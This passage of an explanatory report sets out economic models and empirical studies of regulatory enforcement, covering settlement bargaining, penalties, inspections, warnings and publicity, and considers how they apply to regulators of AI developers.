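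#### The value of a ruling

One such reason is precedent. Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that divorcing spouses have little use for a ruling that guides future cases, since they don't expect to be in court again. Insurance companies and other "repeat players" do, and so does a regulator. If a ruling is worth €20 million to the regulator in the first example, the lowest settlement it will accept rises from €55 million to €75 million. The company will pay at most €70 million, so they go to court.

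The benefit of a favourable ruling can be much larger than that. A decision that raised the chance of winning from 30% to 60% in 50 similar cases would add €30 million to the expected price of each, or €1.5 billion in total. A bad ruling would take away as much, so a regulator has reason to choose its first court case carefully. Large companies also face repeated cases, and one that fears an unfavourable precedent will pay more to avoid a ruling. This can make a deal possible again, though each such deal leaves the law less clear for everyone else.

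### How a regulator's case differs from a private lawsuit

The models above come mostly from disputes in which one private party wants money from another. A regulator has different aims, and the company faces different pressures. The table changes one feature of the first example at a time, with amounts in millions of euros.

| Change to the example | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company pays | Is a deal possible? |
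|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 70 | Yes |
| The regulator values each euro of the fine at 20 cents | 35 | 70 | Yes, possibly at a much lower price |
| Losing would also cost the company 50 in lost business | 55 | 100 | Yes, probably at a higher price |
| The disputed conduct earns 3 a month during an 18-month case, and a settlement would stop it | 55 | 16 | No |

Regulators generally don't keep the fines they impose. If a regulator cares little about the money, its own costs matter more by comparison, and in the table it would accept half of what the company would have paid. Settling for less isn't necessarily bad for the public, because the regulator's main aim is usually to change the company's conduct.

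Bargaining is more flexible when a company can offer to change its conduct as well as pay a fine. Mnookin and Kornhauser observed that divorcing spouses who value money and time with their children differently can both gain by trading one for the other. Similarly, suppose a developer could give outside evaluators access to its models for €5 million, and the regulator valued that access as much as €20 million in fines. Both would gain if the developer granted access in return for a fine €10 million lower.

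Daughety and Reinganum cite Steven Shavell's point that settlement talks over something indivisible can fail even if both sides forecast the same result. Sole custody of a child is the usual example. A demand that a developer withdraw a model raises a similar problem, although the two sides can often compromise, such as by releasing the model to fewer users.

A promise about future conduct is also harder to enforce than a payment. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe how a divorced father who pays support monthly keeps some power to respond if the mother stops his visits. A regulator can similarly close a case in stages, so the company has a reason to keep its promises until the last stage is complete.

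#### Delay

Most of these models leave out the effects of delay. *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement* (Hubbard 2018) shows that a defendant who gains from delay can keep negotiating with no intention of agreeing. The plaintiff's only answer is to sue, and serious bargaining starts after that. This can happen even if both sides know everything about the case and agree on who would win. Hubbard's example is ordinary debt collection, where creditors have to sue even though nobody disputes the debt.

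A company that profits from disputed conduct can gain more from continued talks than from a good settlement. In the last row of the table, the company expects to lose €70 million by fighting but earns €54 million while the case runs, so it will pay only €16 million to end the case now. A regulator can change that calculation by setting a deadline, as Ofcom does in compliance remediation, or by ordering the company to stop while the case continues. If the regulator has neither power, Hubbard's argument suggests that it should open formal proceedings early, and that doing so need not mean talks have failed.

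The risk is greater where products change quickly, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time a decision arrives. An order to change it would then achieve little.

#### Publicity

A public finding can drive away a company's customers, investors or staff, and this loss may exceed the fine. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that in July 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. The authority also announced that it had found problems in the service's safeguards for minors and its age checks. For a company whose users include children, that announcement may well have done more harm than the fine.

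Fear of publicity raises the amount a company will pay to settle, but only if settling keeps the matter quiet. If the regulator publishes its settlements in as much detail as its findings, the company has less to gain from a deal. If it publishes nothing, it should ask for more in return for its silence.

### Why contested cases are a poor guide to compliance

Some kinds of case are more likely to settle than others, so the cases that reach a decision aren't representative. Klerman and Lee regard this selection effect as Priest and Klein's most lasting contribution. In the example of careless and careful companies, the regulator would win half its cases if all of them went to a decision. It wins only a fifth of its contested cases because the careless companies have already settled. Someone who saw only that win rate might wrongly conclude that the regulator mostly accuses careful companies.

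The best evidence comes from studies that look at both settled cases and trials. David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to review the files of American medical malpractice claims. According to Klerman and Lee, 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error. Parties settled the well-founded claims more often, as Bebchuk's model predicts if doctors know more than patients about what went wrong.

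Settled cases don't differ from contested ones in a consistent way. Klerman studied private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, when judges took jury verdicts even in cases the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the contested cases but only 37% in the settled ones. In a sample of New York injury claims, however, Klerman, Lee and Eric Helland found hardly any difference in value between trials and settlements. So nobody can tell which cases a regulator has settled, or how serious they were, from the ones it fought.

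Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that go to trial if both sides have the same amount at stake and forecast accurately. Most studies have found other rates, partly because Priest and Klein overestimated how many cases settle. They saw that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and later research put the settlement rate at about two thirds. It is easy to make the same mistake with a regulator's files, because a case closed without a penalty may have led to a real fix or may have lapsed.

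The number of contested cases is no better as a measure of compliance. In the first example, the two sides would settle at either a 60% or a 30% chance of a fine. At 3%, the regulator would drop the case, so it wouldn't be contested either. A regulator that companies fear and one that they ignore can both go years without a contested decision.

A change in one regulator's win rate over time can still be a sign that the quality of its cases or the law itself has changed. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected American workers to bring weaker discrimination claims during recessions, when suing is more attractive because new jobs are scarce. They found that plaintiffs' win rate at trial did fall in those periods.

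## How can rare penalties produce broad compliance?

The bargaining models apply once a regulator suspects a company. Most companies never come under suspicion, but a regulator with few staff still needs them to comply. Economists and legal scholars have offered several explanations for why such companies might comply. These rest on different assumptions, so a regulator that relies on one needs to know whether its assumptions hold.

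### Becker's rule

The simplest account comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), which assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money in other ways. In the version for companies, given in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a company complies if complying costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If compliance costs €1 million a year and the chance of a fine is 5%, the fine has to be at least €20 million for the company to comply.

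Larger fines can make up for rarer ones only up to a point, because laws cap fines and a company can't pay more than it owns. Heyes cites evidence that some American corporations moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits how much a regulator can collect. Larger fines also give companies a reason to spend more on contesting them. They can discourage honesty too. A tanker captain who faces a ruinous penalty for an oil spill may not report it, which delays the clean-up.

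### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American environmental regulators seemed to get far more compliance than Becker's rule predicts. Heyes repeats Harrington's figures for Connecticut, which in an average year sent about 800 notices of violation and imposed 21 penalties averaging $221. A company that the state had already caught therefore faced an expected penalty of less than $6, yet most companies were believed to comply most of the time.

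Bad data may explain part of the puzzle. Heyes notes that officials usually list a company as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Another early study found that 65% of industrial sources broke the limits at some time, but did so only 11% of the time. So most companies in an industry can be complying at any given moment even if most of them sometimes break the rules.

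The EU's carbon market has better records and shows the same pattern. Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans (2025), in *Policing carbon markets*, report that 98.8% of installations have complied since 2006, according to official data. The rest should have paid €13 billion in fines, but governments appear to have collected only €2.1 billion. Differences in the likelihood and size of fines across countries and years explained only a tenth of the variation in compliance. Naming and shaming had little visible effect either, so the high compliance remains largely unexplained.

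### Earning the way out of a watched group

Harrington's explanation was that a company cares about how the regulator will treat it later as well as about today's fine. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out the model. The regulator sorts companies into two groups by their record:

- In the good group, inspections are rare. A company that an inspector catches in breach pays little or nothing but moves to the watched group.
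- In the watched group, inspections are frequent and a breach brings a real fine. A company that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the good group.

Suppose complying costs a company *c* in each period. Inspectors visit 10% of the good group and 50% of the watched group each period. Companies in the good group pay no fines, and a company in the watched group that passes an inspection has a 20% chance of release. The company's discount factor is 0.95, so it counts a cost of €1 in the next period as 95 cents today.

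A company that cheats in the good group and complies in the watched group has a 10% chance of moving from good to watched in any period. Its chance of moving back is also 10%, because that requires both an inspection (50%) and a release (20%). It therefore spends half its time in each group and complies half the time. It never pays a fine, because it cheats only in the good group, where there are no fines.

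If only the fine mattered, Becker's rule would require a fine of at least 2*c* to make a company in the watched group comply, because its chance of inspection is 50%. But complying also gives the company a chance of release into the good group. Its expected total cost, with future costs discounted, is 12.08*c* if it starts in the watched group and 7.92*c* if it starts in the good group, so release is worth 4.17*c*. A 10% chance of release one period from now is worth 0.95 × 0.1 × 4.17*c*, or about 0.40*c*. The fine therefore has to cover only the remaining 0.60*c* of the cost of complying. Since the company would pay the fine only half the time, a fine of about 1.21*c* is enough.

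Harrington's scheme also saves inspections. The regulator inspects an average of 30% of companies per period. If it spread those inspections evenly and kept the same fine, a cheating company would expect to pay 0.36*c* in fines, and no company would comply. The regulator could use the fine alone to keep half the companies in compliance and ignore the rest, but that would take about 41 inspections per 100 companies instead of 30.

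The regulator can choose how quickly it releases companies, and this choice involves a trade-off. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Chance of release after a clean inspection | Share of time the company complies | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.72*c* |
| 20% | 50% | 1.21*c* |
| 50% | 29% | 0.76*c* |
| 100% | 17% | 0.47*c* |

If companies that comply return to the good group quickly, a smaller fine is enough to make them comply, because the reward comes soon. But they then spend most of their time in the good group, where they cheat. Harrington's model can therefore explain why companies comply much of the time with hardly any fines, but getting them to comply nearly all the time requires returning them to the good group slowly and setting a fine close to the one required under Becker's rule.

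The result depends heavily on the regulator knowing what compliance costs. Harrington assumed identical companies with known costs, and *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that the result need not hold otherwise. In the example, a regulator that sets the fine at 1.21*c* gets no compliance from a company whose costs are 10% higher than the regulator thought, because that company prefers to stay in the watched group and pay the fines.

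The company also has to care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.8, the smallest fine that produces compliance rises to 1.56*c*, and with 0.5 it rises to 1.83*c*. A start-up that may run out of money within a year has little reason to try to return to the good group.

A regulator could add a third group for habitual offenders, which companies can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1984 model by Joseph Greenberg in which such a group greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes wrongly find a compliant company in breach, every company eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period.

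### Leniency in one place for compliance in another

Heyes and Rickman (1999) applied a similar idea, which they call regulatory dealing, to a regulator that oversees the same company in several places. In their example, as given in Heyes's survey, a company has two sites, complying costs 15 at each, and the largest possible penalty is 10 per site. If the regulator punishes every breach, the company breaks the rules at both sites and pays 20 in fines. If the regulator offers to ignore one site in return for compliance at the other, the company accepts because it pays only 15. Compliance rises from zero to half the sites, and the company pays no fines.

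The deal reduces compliance when a company would have complied at both sites anyway. If complying cost 8 at each site, full enforcement would secure both sites, while the deal would secure only one. A regulator rarely knows a company's costs, so it has to consider the whole range. Suppose costs at each site are spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the regulator offers every company the same deal. With a maximum penalty of 10, the deal raises compliance from 25% to 37.5% of sites. With a penalty of 20, it makes no difference, and with a penalty of 30, it cuts compliance from 75% to 50%. The deal therefore helps regulators only when their penalties are weak.

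It also needs the regulator to control who enforces the law. If an environmental group can sue over the site that the regulator agreed to ignore and win the same penalty of 10, the deal costs the company 25. Breaking the rules at both sites still costs 20, so the company refuses the deal. Heyes concludes that private lawsuits can reduce compliance in both this model and Harrington's, because they take away the leniency that the regulator offers.

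The AI Office could make the same kind of trade, because it checks the same developer's documentation, copyright policy and safety work. It might overlook a thin training summary from a developer that opens its models to outside evaluators. But that trade would harm the authors whose work the developer used, and they would have no say in it.

### Cooperation that both sides can withdraw

In both of these models, the regulator gains compliance by tolerating some breaches. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) describes a regulator that gives companies flexibility in how they meet the rules, using an example that builds on two California air pollution cases. In one district, the company and the agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions more, and more cheaply, than the equipment the law required. In another, they fought for years, and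 the company ended up installing the smallest device the law allowed and running it badly.

Scholz turned these cases into illustrative yearly figures, with the company's costs in millions of dollars and the pollution cut in tons.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies in good faith | Company pays 2; agency gets 100 tons | Company pays 4; agency gets 125 tons |
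| Company evades | Company pays 1; agency gets 50 tons | Company pays 3; agency gets 75 tons |

If the company and the agency meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does. The agency gains 25 tons by enforcing every rule, whatever the company does. The company ends up spending $3 million and the agency gets 75 tons, although both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

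Repeated dealings can change the outcome. Scholz proposes that the agency play tit for tat, starting out flexible and then enforcing strictly against any company that evaded in the previous round. With a discount factor of 0.8, which Scholz considers typical for an industrial company, the total future cost of cooperating is $10 million, compared with $13 million for evading every time and $11.7 million for alternating between the two. Cooperation is the company's best choice if its discount factor is above 0.5.

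The agency has to find out what the company did soon enough to respond. Scholz models uncertainty about the company's behavior as longer rounds in a repeated game. If the agency needs two years to discover evasion, the effective discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the company still does better by cooperating. If it needs four years, the factor falls to 0.41, and the company does better by evading. Scholz lists the number of sites per inspector as one sign of this problem. The American workplace safety agency had 1,515, compared with 77 in the part of the Food and Drug Administration that covered food processing and storage.

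In another numerical example from Scholz's model, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.67. If flexibility lowers a cooperative company's costs by 10%, the threshold drops to 0.23. But if the agency gets better at monitoring cooperative companies and not evasive ones, the threshold can rise to 0.92, because lighter supervision was part of the reward for cooperating. An agency can also undermine cooperation by using each improvement as a reason to demand more. Companies that expect this have a reason to resist together.

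### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite based the enforcement pyramid in their 1992 book on tit for tat. According to *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, the talks at the pyramid's base appeal to people's sense of social responsibility. The book owes much of its influence to a compromise between punishment and persuasion. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite's view that it reconciles evidence that "sometimes punishment works and sometimes it backfires" with similar evidence about persuasion.

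Braithwaite noted that the two approaches make conflicting assumptions about human motives. Scholz assumes that companies cooperate only out of self-interest. The pyramid allows for companies that want to obey the law and might resent a regulator that treats them as suspects. Scholz cites an estimate that shows why a regulator might need both views. Chester Bowles, who worked in the American office that controlled prices during the Second World War, thought that about 20% of companies would obey any rule and about 5% would never obey. The other 75% would comply only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing.

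These were one official's impressions, but they suggest how a regulator could get broad compliance while penalising few companies. Out of 1,000 companies, it would have to act against the 50 that never obey. If it didn't, the 750 that are watching could stop obeying too.

The pyramid works only if the regulator can escalate and each step is a credible threat on its own. A regulator whose only power was to ban a product could not credibly threaten to use it over a late document, so it needs smaller penalties too. Starting at the bottom can also delay compliance. If each of four steps takes three months, a company that gives in only at the end of the last one gains a year of non-compliance.

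The regulator has to learn of a breach before it can respond, and the pyramid offers little help with that. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, observe that researchers have extensively studied what inspectors do once on site. They ask what theories of enforcement offer regulators that also struggle to detect breaches and to move staff to where the problems are.

### Why a bigger fine may not reduce violations

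So far, the regulator has followed a fixed policy. In the inspection game, it decides whether an inspection is worth the effort, just as the company decides whether to cheat. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the game's best-known result, that the equilibrium crime rate depends on neither the size of the penalty nor the criminal's gain.

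Suppose cheating saves a company *c* and the fine is 10*c*. An inspection costs the regulator 1, and catching a violator is worth 5 to it. The company cheats if the chance of inspection is below 10%, and the regulator inspects if the chance of cheating is above 20%. If companies always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting, and companies would start to cheat. If they always cheated, the regulator would always inspect, and they would stop. The two sides are in balance only when companies cheat 20% of the time and the regulator inspects 10% of the time.

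If the fine doubles to 20*c*, a 5% chance of inspection is enough to make companies indifferent between complying and cheating, so the regulator halves its inspections. Companies still cheat 20% of the time, because that rate depends only on the regulator's own costs and benefits. The share of companies that pay a fine in any period falls from 2% to 1%, although compliance has not changed. Reducing cheating in this game requires cheaper inspections or a regulator that cares more about catching violators. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, cheating would fall to 10%.

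This result would disappear if the regulator could commit to always inspecting 11% of companies, since a calculating company would then always comply. But inspectors would find nothing, and a government looking for savings might cut the inspections. Commitment can also go wrong because of the inspector's incentives. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, let the inspector move first and found that giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more violations. An inspector rewarded for each catch may prefer to inspect just rarely enough that companies keep cheating. This is a reason not to judge a regulator by the number of fines it issues.

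### Limited capacity and the tipping point

A regulator with a fixed budget can't respond to more violations with more prosecutions. Nyborg and Telle (2003) model the consequences in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*. They had noticed that the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority almost always answered a violation with a warning letter and hardly ever used the severe penalties available to it, yet most companies complied after the letter.

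Take a regulator that oversees 40 companies and can prosecute two a year. It knows who is in breach and picks its two cases at random, and a conviction costs a company ten times what compliance would have cost. (In Nyborg and Telle's version, the regulator pursues every violator and the penalty shrinks as it spreads its budget more thinly, but the logic is the same.)

| Violators | Chance of prosecution for each | Expected penalty |
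|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10*c* |
| 5 | 40% | 4*c* |
| 10 | 20% | 2*c* |
| 20 | 10% | *c* |
| 40 | 5% | 0.5*c* |

If every company complies, any one company would certainly be prosecuted for cheating, so it doesn't cheat. If every company cheats, each one expects to pay half of what compliance would cost, so none of them has a reason to stop. Both situations are stable under the same law, budget and fine. The tipping point is 20 violators. If companies judge the risk by what happened last year, fewer than 20 violators in one year will lead to full compliance the next, and more than 20 will lead to none.

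The tipping point equals the number of prosecutions the regulator can manage times the ratio of the penalty to the cost of compliance. A third prosecution a year would raise it from 20 violators to 30, as would a penalty of 15*c*. A larger penalty helps in this model because the regulator always uses its full capacity, whereas in the inspection game the regulator inspects less when the penalty rises. Which model fits depends on whether a regulator's budget or its own judgement of what is worth pursuing determines its effort.

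Restoring compliance takes much more enforcement capacity than maintaining it. With two prosecutions a year, the regulator has far more capacity than it needs to deter one company. Once all 40 are cheating, it needs at least five a year to make complying the better choice again. In Nyborg and Telle's example with 1,000 companies, a budget of just over $10,000 keeps full compliance stable without the regulator ever spending it, but restoring compliance after a collapse takes more than $10 million. Governments can raise a regulator's budget in a crisis, but the companies may all have started cheating by the time the money arrives.

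#### Why warnings protect the good state

Companies sometimes break a rule by accident, and enough accidents in one year can push the number of violators past the tipping point. Suppose the rules in the example are new, and a company that tries to comply fails 40% of the time. On average, 16 companies break the rules each year, which is below the tipping point. But in any given year there is about a 7% chance of more than 20 violators, and over ten years the chance of at least one such year is more than 50%.

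A warning gives each company a second attempt before the regulator counts it as a violator. If companies also fail the second attempt 40% of the time, only 16% of them, or about six, remain in breach. The chance that more than 20 remain in breach in a year falls to about one in nine million. Warnings are free in this model, and the regulator can save its two prosecutions for companies that ignore them. In Nyborg and Telle's example, with 1,000 companies, a tipping point of 10 and an error rate of 0.8%, the chance of losing control in any one period is 18% without warnings and practically zero with them.

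These calculations assume that companies make mistakes independently. Under a new law, many may misread the same unclear duty in the same year, and 21 of 40 could then be in breach at once. Warnings still help in that case, as long as the letters explain the duty clearly enough for companies to comply on their second attempt.

Nyborg and Telle extend the argument to publicity. Press coverage may severely damage a company's reputation if it is the only one the regulator prosecutes that year, but each company gets little coverage if the regulator prosecutes half the industry. Bad publicity therefore also has a tipping point, and prosecutions stay newsworthy when the regulator keeps them rare.

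In the model, a company never gains by waiting for a warning before it complies. The regulator checks every company in every period, so it always warns a company that violates the rules. That company must then pay the full cost of compliance plus the cost of proving that it has changed. Nyborg and Telle point out that their conclusions may fail if a company can switch compliance on and off cheaply, or if the regulator detects few violations.

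The second condition matters most where breaches are hard to see from outside. If the regulator discovers only one violator in ten, and proving a late fix costs a company an extra 20% of the cost of compliance, waiting for the letter costs 0.12*c* on average, compared with *c* for complying from the start. Unless the regulator also penalises some first offences, a company that thinks only about money will wait.

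## Do penalties change companies that were not penalised?

A regulator that penalises few companies relies on those penalties to deter the rest. General deterrence, the effect of a penalty on companies that only heard about it, is hard to measure because regulators don't penalise at random. If a state fines companies mainly when pollution is bad, fines and violations will rise together even if the fines deter violations. The best studies find ways around this problem.

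### Fines at American paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so violations showed up even without an inspection. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills committed 423 violations, and regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

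Shimshack and Ward found that mills broke their limits less often in the year after the regulator had fined any mill in the same state. One more fine cut the probability of a violation across the state by about 64%, counting only the effect that all mills shared. The additional effect on the fined mill itself raised the reduction to 67%, but this increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

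The reduction is large as a percentage but modest in absolute terms, because only about 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. A state with ten mills would average about 2.4 violations a year, and one fine would prevent about 1.5 of them. If the mills were alike, nine tenths of that benefit would come from the nine mills that were not fined.

In the second year the estimated reduction shrank to 27% and was no longer statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills don't know exactly how strict their regulator is, so they judge it mainly by its recent actions.

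Regulators also took 44 formal non-monetary actions, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance. These had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. With only 44 cases, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it did not test phone calls or ordinary warning letters. An additional inspection reduced violations over the following year, but by much less than an additional fine.

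The study also bears on the old question of whether the certainty of a penalty deters more than its severity. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%. On that estimate, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%, far less than the effect of imposing one at all.

Regulators didn't impose these fines at random, so a state might have fined a mill after a bad spell that would have ended anyway. This is less likely because a mill's bad spells faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Mills might also have started hiding violations to avoid fines, rather than committing fewer. But they reported much the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present, and falsifying a report could lead to prison.

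### Mills that were already complying

Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that companies comfortably within the law react when a regulator fines somebody else, although Becker's rule gives them no reason to. The extended data cover 251 mills in 28 states up to 2004 and include 39 fines. The average mill discharged only 30% to 40% of what its permit allowed. After a fine on another mill in the same state, average discharges fell by about 6% for one pollutant and 8% for the other.

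Discharges fell at every level that Shimshack and Ward measured, including among mills that typically discharged well below the limit. The effect vanished when they randomly reassigned the fines among the mills as a check.

The likely reason is that discharges fluctuate. Mills clean their wastewater with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, so even a careful mill can exceed its limit in some months. About half of the violations for one pollutant came from mills that normally discharged less than half the permitted amount. When a fine seems more likely, such a mill has a reason to reduce its discharges further below the limit. Counting only violations therefore understates the effect of a fine, at least where companies can break a rule by accident.

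### Whether to concentrate on repeat offenders

Harrington's model implies that regulators should watch past offenders more closely, and most regulators treat them more harshly. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, tested whether this approach produces the most compliance. They studied 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 American states from 2000 to 2006. About a fifth of the plants were frequent violators, with at least four months of serious violations. These plants were in violation 13% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the rest, and they paid about six times as much per violation.

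A threat against frequent violators takes more enforcement to maintain because the regulator has to carry it out so often. To make each violation cost $1,000 on average, the regulator would have to impose about $13,000 in penalties a month on 100 frequent violators, but only about $400 on 100 infrequent ones. Frequent violators avoided more violations than infrequent ones did when the expected penalty rose. Even so, extra enforcement prevented more than ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators.

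Shimshack and Ward argue that near-total leniency towards occasional offenders gives up deterrence that regulators could achieve with little effort. This doesn't mean that regulators should fine occasional offenders as heavily as habitual ones, and Shimshack and Ward don't recommend it. They also assume that the regulator learns of violations easily because the plants report them, whereas in Harrington's model inspections are scarce. So the better strategy depends partly on whether a regulator finds it harder to detect breaches or to punish them.

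Harrington's model also assumes that companies calculate precisely. Cason and Gangadharan tested it in a laboratory, and participants broke the rules more often when compliance cost more, as the model predicts. But their behavior changed gradually, whereas the model predicts a sudden switch once compliance becomes too expensive.

### Publicity as a penalty

Penalties can deter other companies only if those companies hear about them. Thornton and colleagues surveyed 233 American manufacturing firms and found that firms that could recall more enforcement actions against others were more likely to say they had improved their own environmental performance. Johnson points out in *Regulation by Shaming* (2017) that the causality could run the other way, since firms that care about compliance may pay more attention to enforcement news.

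Johnson ran a cleaner test using a policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff publicly, so companies had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. Johnson compared workplaces near a company penalised just above the cutoff with workplaces near a company penalised just below it. The two companies' penalties were almost the same, so the main difference was publicity.

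When a company's penalty was just below the cutoff for a press release, inspectors later found an average of 2.3 violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. When the penalty was just above it, they found about 0.4 fewer. Regional offices applied the policy loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.4 by 0.24 gives the estimated effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations, or 73%. The margin of error is wide enough that the data are also consistent with a fall of only about a fifth.

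The effect weakened with distance, to 37% for workplaces within 10 kilometres and 30% for those within 50. It did not clearly fade over three years, although the estimates for shorter periods are imprecise. Serious accidents at nearby workplaces also fell. The evidence that the publicised companies themselves improved is weaker, because the result was no longer statistically significant once Johnson left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents.

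Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 2017 draft conservatively put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even 40 inspections would matter to OSHA, which together with its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules in 2016.

Companies seem to have feared how people other than the regulator would react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that company lawyers told OSHA's former director that their clients worried more about the press releases than about the fines. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's safety violations.

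Johnson found that a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres in areas where unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. This suggests that publicity deters other companies when someone with bargaining power can use it against them.

### Announcing more inspections

Warning companies that penalties may come is different from publicising an actual penalty. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, tested a warning in a randomised experiment with the Norwegian environmental protection agency. Before 2007, the agency had hardly checked importers of goods such as toys and electronics for hazardous substances. It then began audits, choosing at random from 1,975 firms which to audit, how to audit them, and which to tell in advance that audits would become more frequent. It had carried out 534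 audits by 2010.

| What the agency varied | Share of audited firms with a violation | Share in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Letter announcing more frequent audits | 41% | 33% (no letter) |
| Audit in the previous year | 26% | 41% (no audit) |
| Inspector's visit | 54% | 30% (firm audited itself) |

The letter had no measurable benefit. Firms that received it had slightly more violations, though the difference could be due to chance. Telle's estimates, adjusted for the type of firm and the year, make a fall of more than about ten percentage points unlikely. An audit, by contrast, cut a firm's own violations the next year by almost 40%, and a visit from an inspector cut them by about 70%.

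Telle's explanation is that firms expected a warning before any penalty, so they had little reason to comply until an inspector arrived. Other explanations are possible, including that some firms never read the letter.

Experiments with taxpayers have had similarly modest results, although they concern people rather than companies. Telle describes a Danish study in which some taxpayers were told they faced a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. They reported more income, but the increase was surprisingly small. In Minnesota, a letter announcing more audits led high-income taxpayers to report less tax than a comparison group.

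The last row of the table compares self-audits with inspections. Because the agency assigned firms to the two methods at random, both groups should have had about the same number of violations. The firms that audited themselves reported far fewer than inspectors found in the other group, even though both used the same form. Telle takes this as evidence of evasion, though some firms may not have known the rules.

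### Minor breaches flourish where enforcement is lax

*A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) argues that Harrington's puzzle of high compliance despite tiny penalties disappears when minor and serious breaches are considered separately. The paper examines Norwegian pollution inspections from 1992 to 2002, covering 794 firms with emission permits. Firms that had to submit annual reports were inspected only about once every 27 months, and inspectors considered prosecution after about 3% of visits.

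Violations were common, so this is not a clear case of high compliance with little enforcement. From 1997, when records improved, inspectors found at least one violation in 79% of inspections and a major one in 12%. Of the firms inspected in that period, 93% had some violation on record. Many of the violations concerned internal routines and equipment upkeep, which the permits also regulate because poor routines make accidents more likely.

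Serious breaches seldom lasted once the agency knew about them. Of the firms that inspectors had recommended for prosecution or more frequent inspections, 76% received one of the two better ratings at the next visit. Only one firm came up for possible prosecution in two inspections in a row. Firms had good reason to respond, because almost every formal accusation ended in a criminal penalty, and some fines reached several hundred thousand euros.

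So companies often broke the rules when the consequence was a letter, and seldom persisted in serious violations that could lead to prosecution. Becker's rule predicts this pattern. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, concluded that unexpectedly high compliance was "a hypothesis rather than an established fact". Their figures cover one country, and inspectors visited suspected offenders more often, which raises the recorded violation rates. The records also contain little information about serious breaches that nobody detected.

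The Norwegian figures are compatible with the results from the paper mills, because in both cases companies appear to have responded to the penalty they realistically expected. The American mills could be fined for exceeding a measurable limit, and they reacted when one of them was fined. The Norwegian importers had good reason to expect no more than a warning at first, and the prospect of more audits did not change their behaviour.

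### How much of this applies to AI developers

These studies all concern industries where somebody can count violations at many similar sites and the regulator has a list of the companies it oversees. Paper mills measure their discharges every month, but AI developers have no comparable number for the quality of a risk assessment. If the European Commission fined one developer, others might improve their testing without anyone being able to prove it. They might also improve only their paperwork, and a regulator relying on their own reports could easily confuse the two.

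There are also far fewer companies. About 30 received the AI Office's first information requests, less than a sixth of the number of mills in the first paper mill study. News of a fine would probably reach all of them, but they differ more than paper mills do, so one developer may learn little about its own risk from another's fine for a missing document. Researchers would also struggle to separate the effect of a single fine from everything else happening in such a small, fast-changing industry.

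The paper mill results suggest that a first fine can matter even if it is small, because it changes what companies believe about the regulator. Developers of general-purpose models still have little evidence of how strict the Commission will be. A fine that a court later overturned could lead them to expect weak enforcement.

Johnson's results are harder to apply to AI. They depend on workers who could make publicity damaging to their employers. AI researchers are hard to replace and may have similar leverage without a union, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

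Telle's experiment most closely resembles what AI regulators have done so far, because it combined announcements with second chances. South Korea's year without fines and Ofcom's compliance remediation are similarly lenient. More than half of the Norwegian importers that inspectors visited were in breach.

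## What does Australia's online safety record show?

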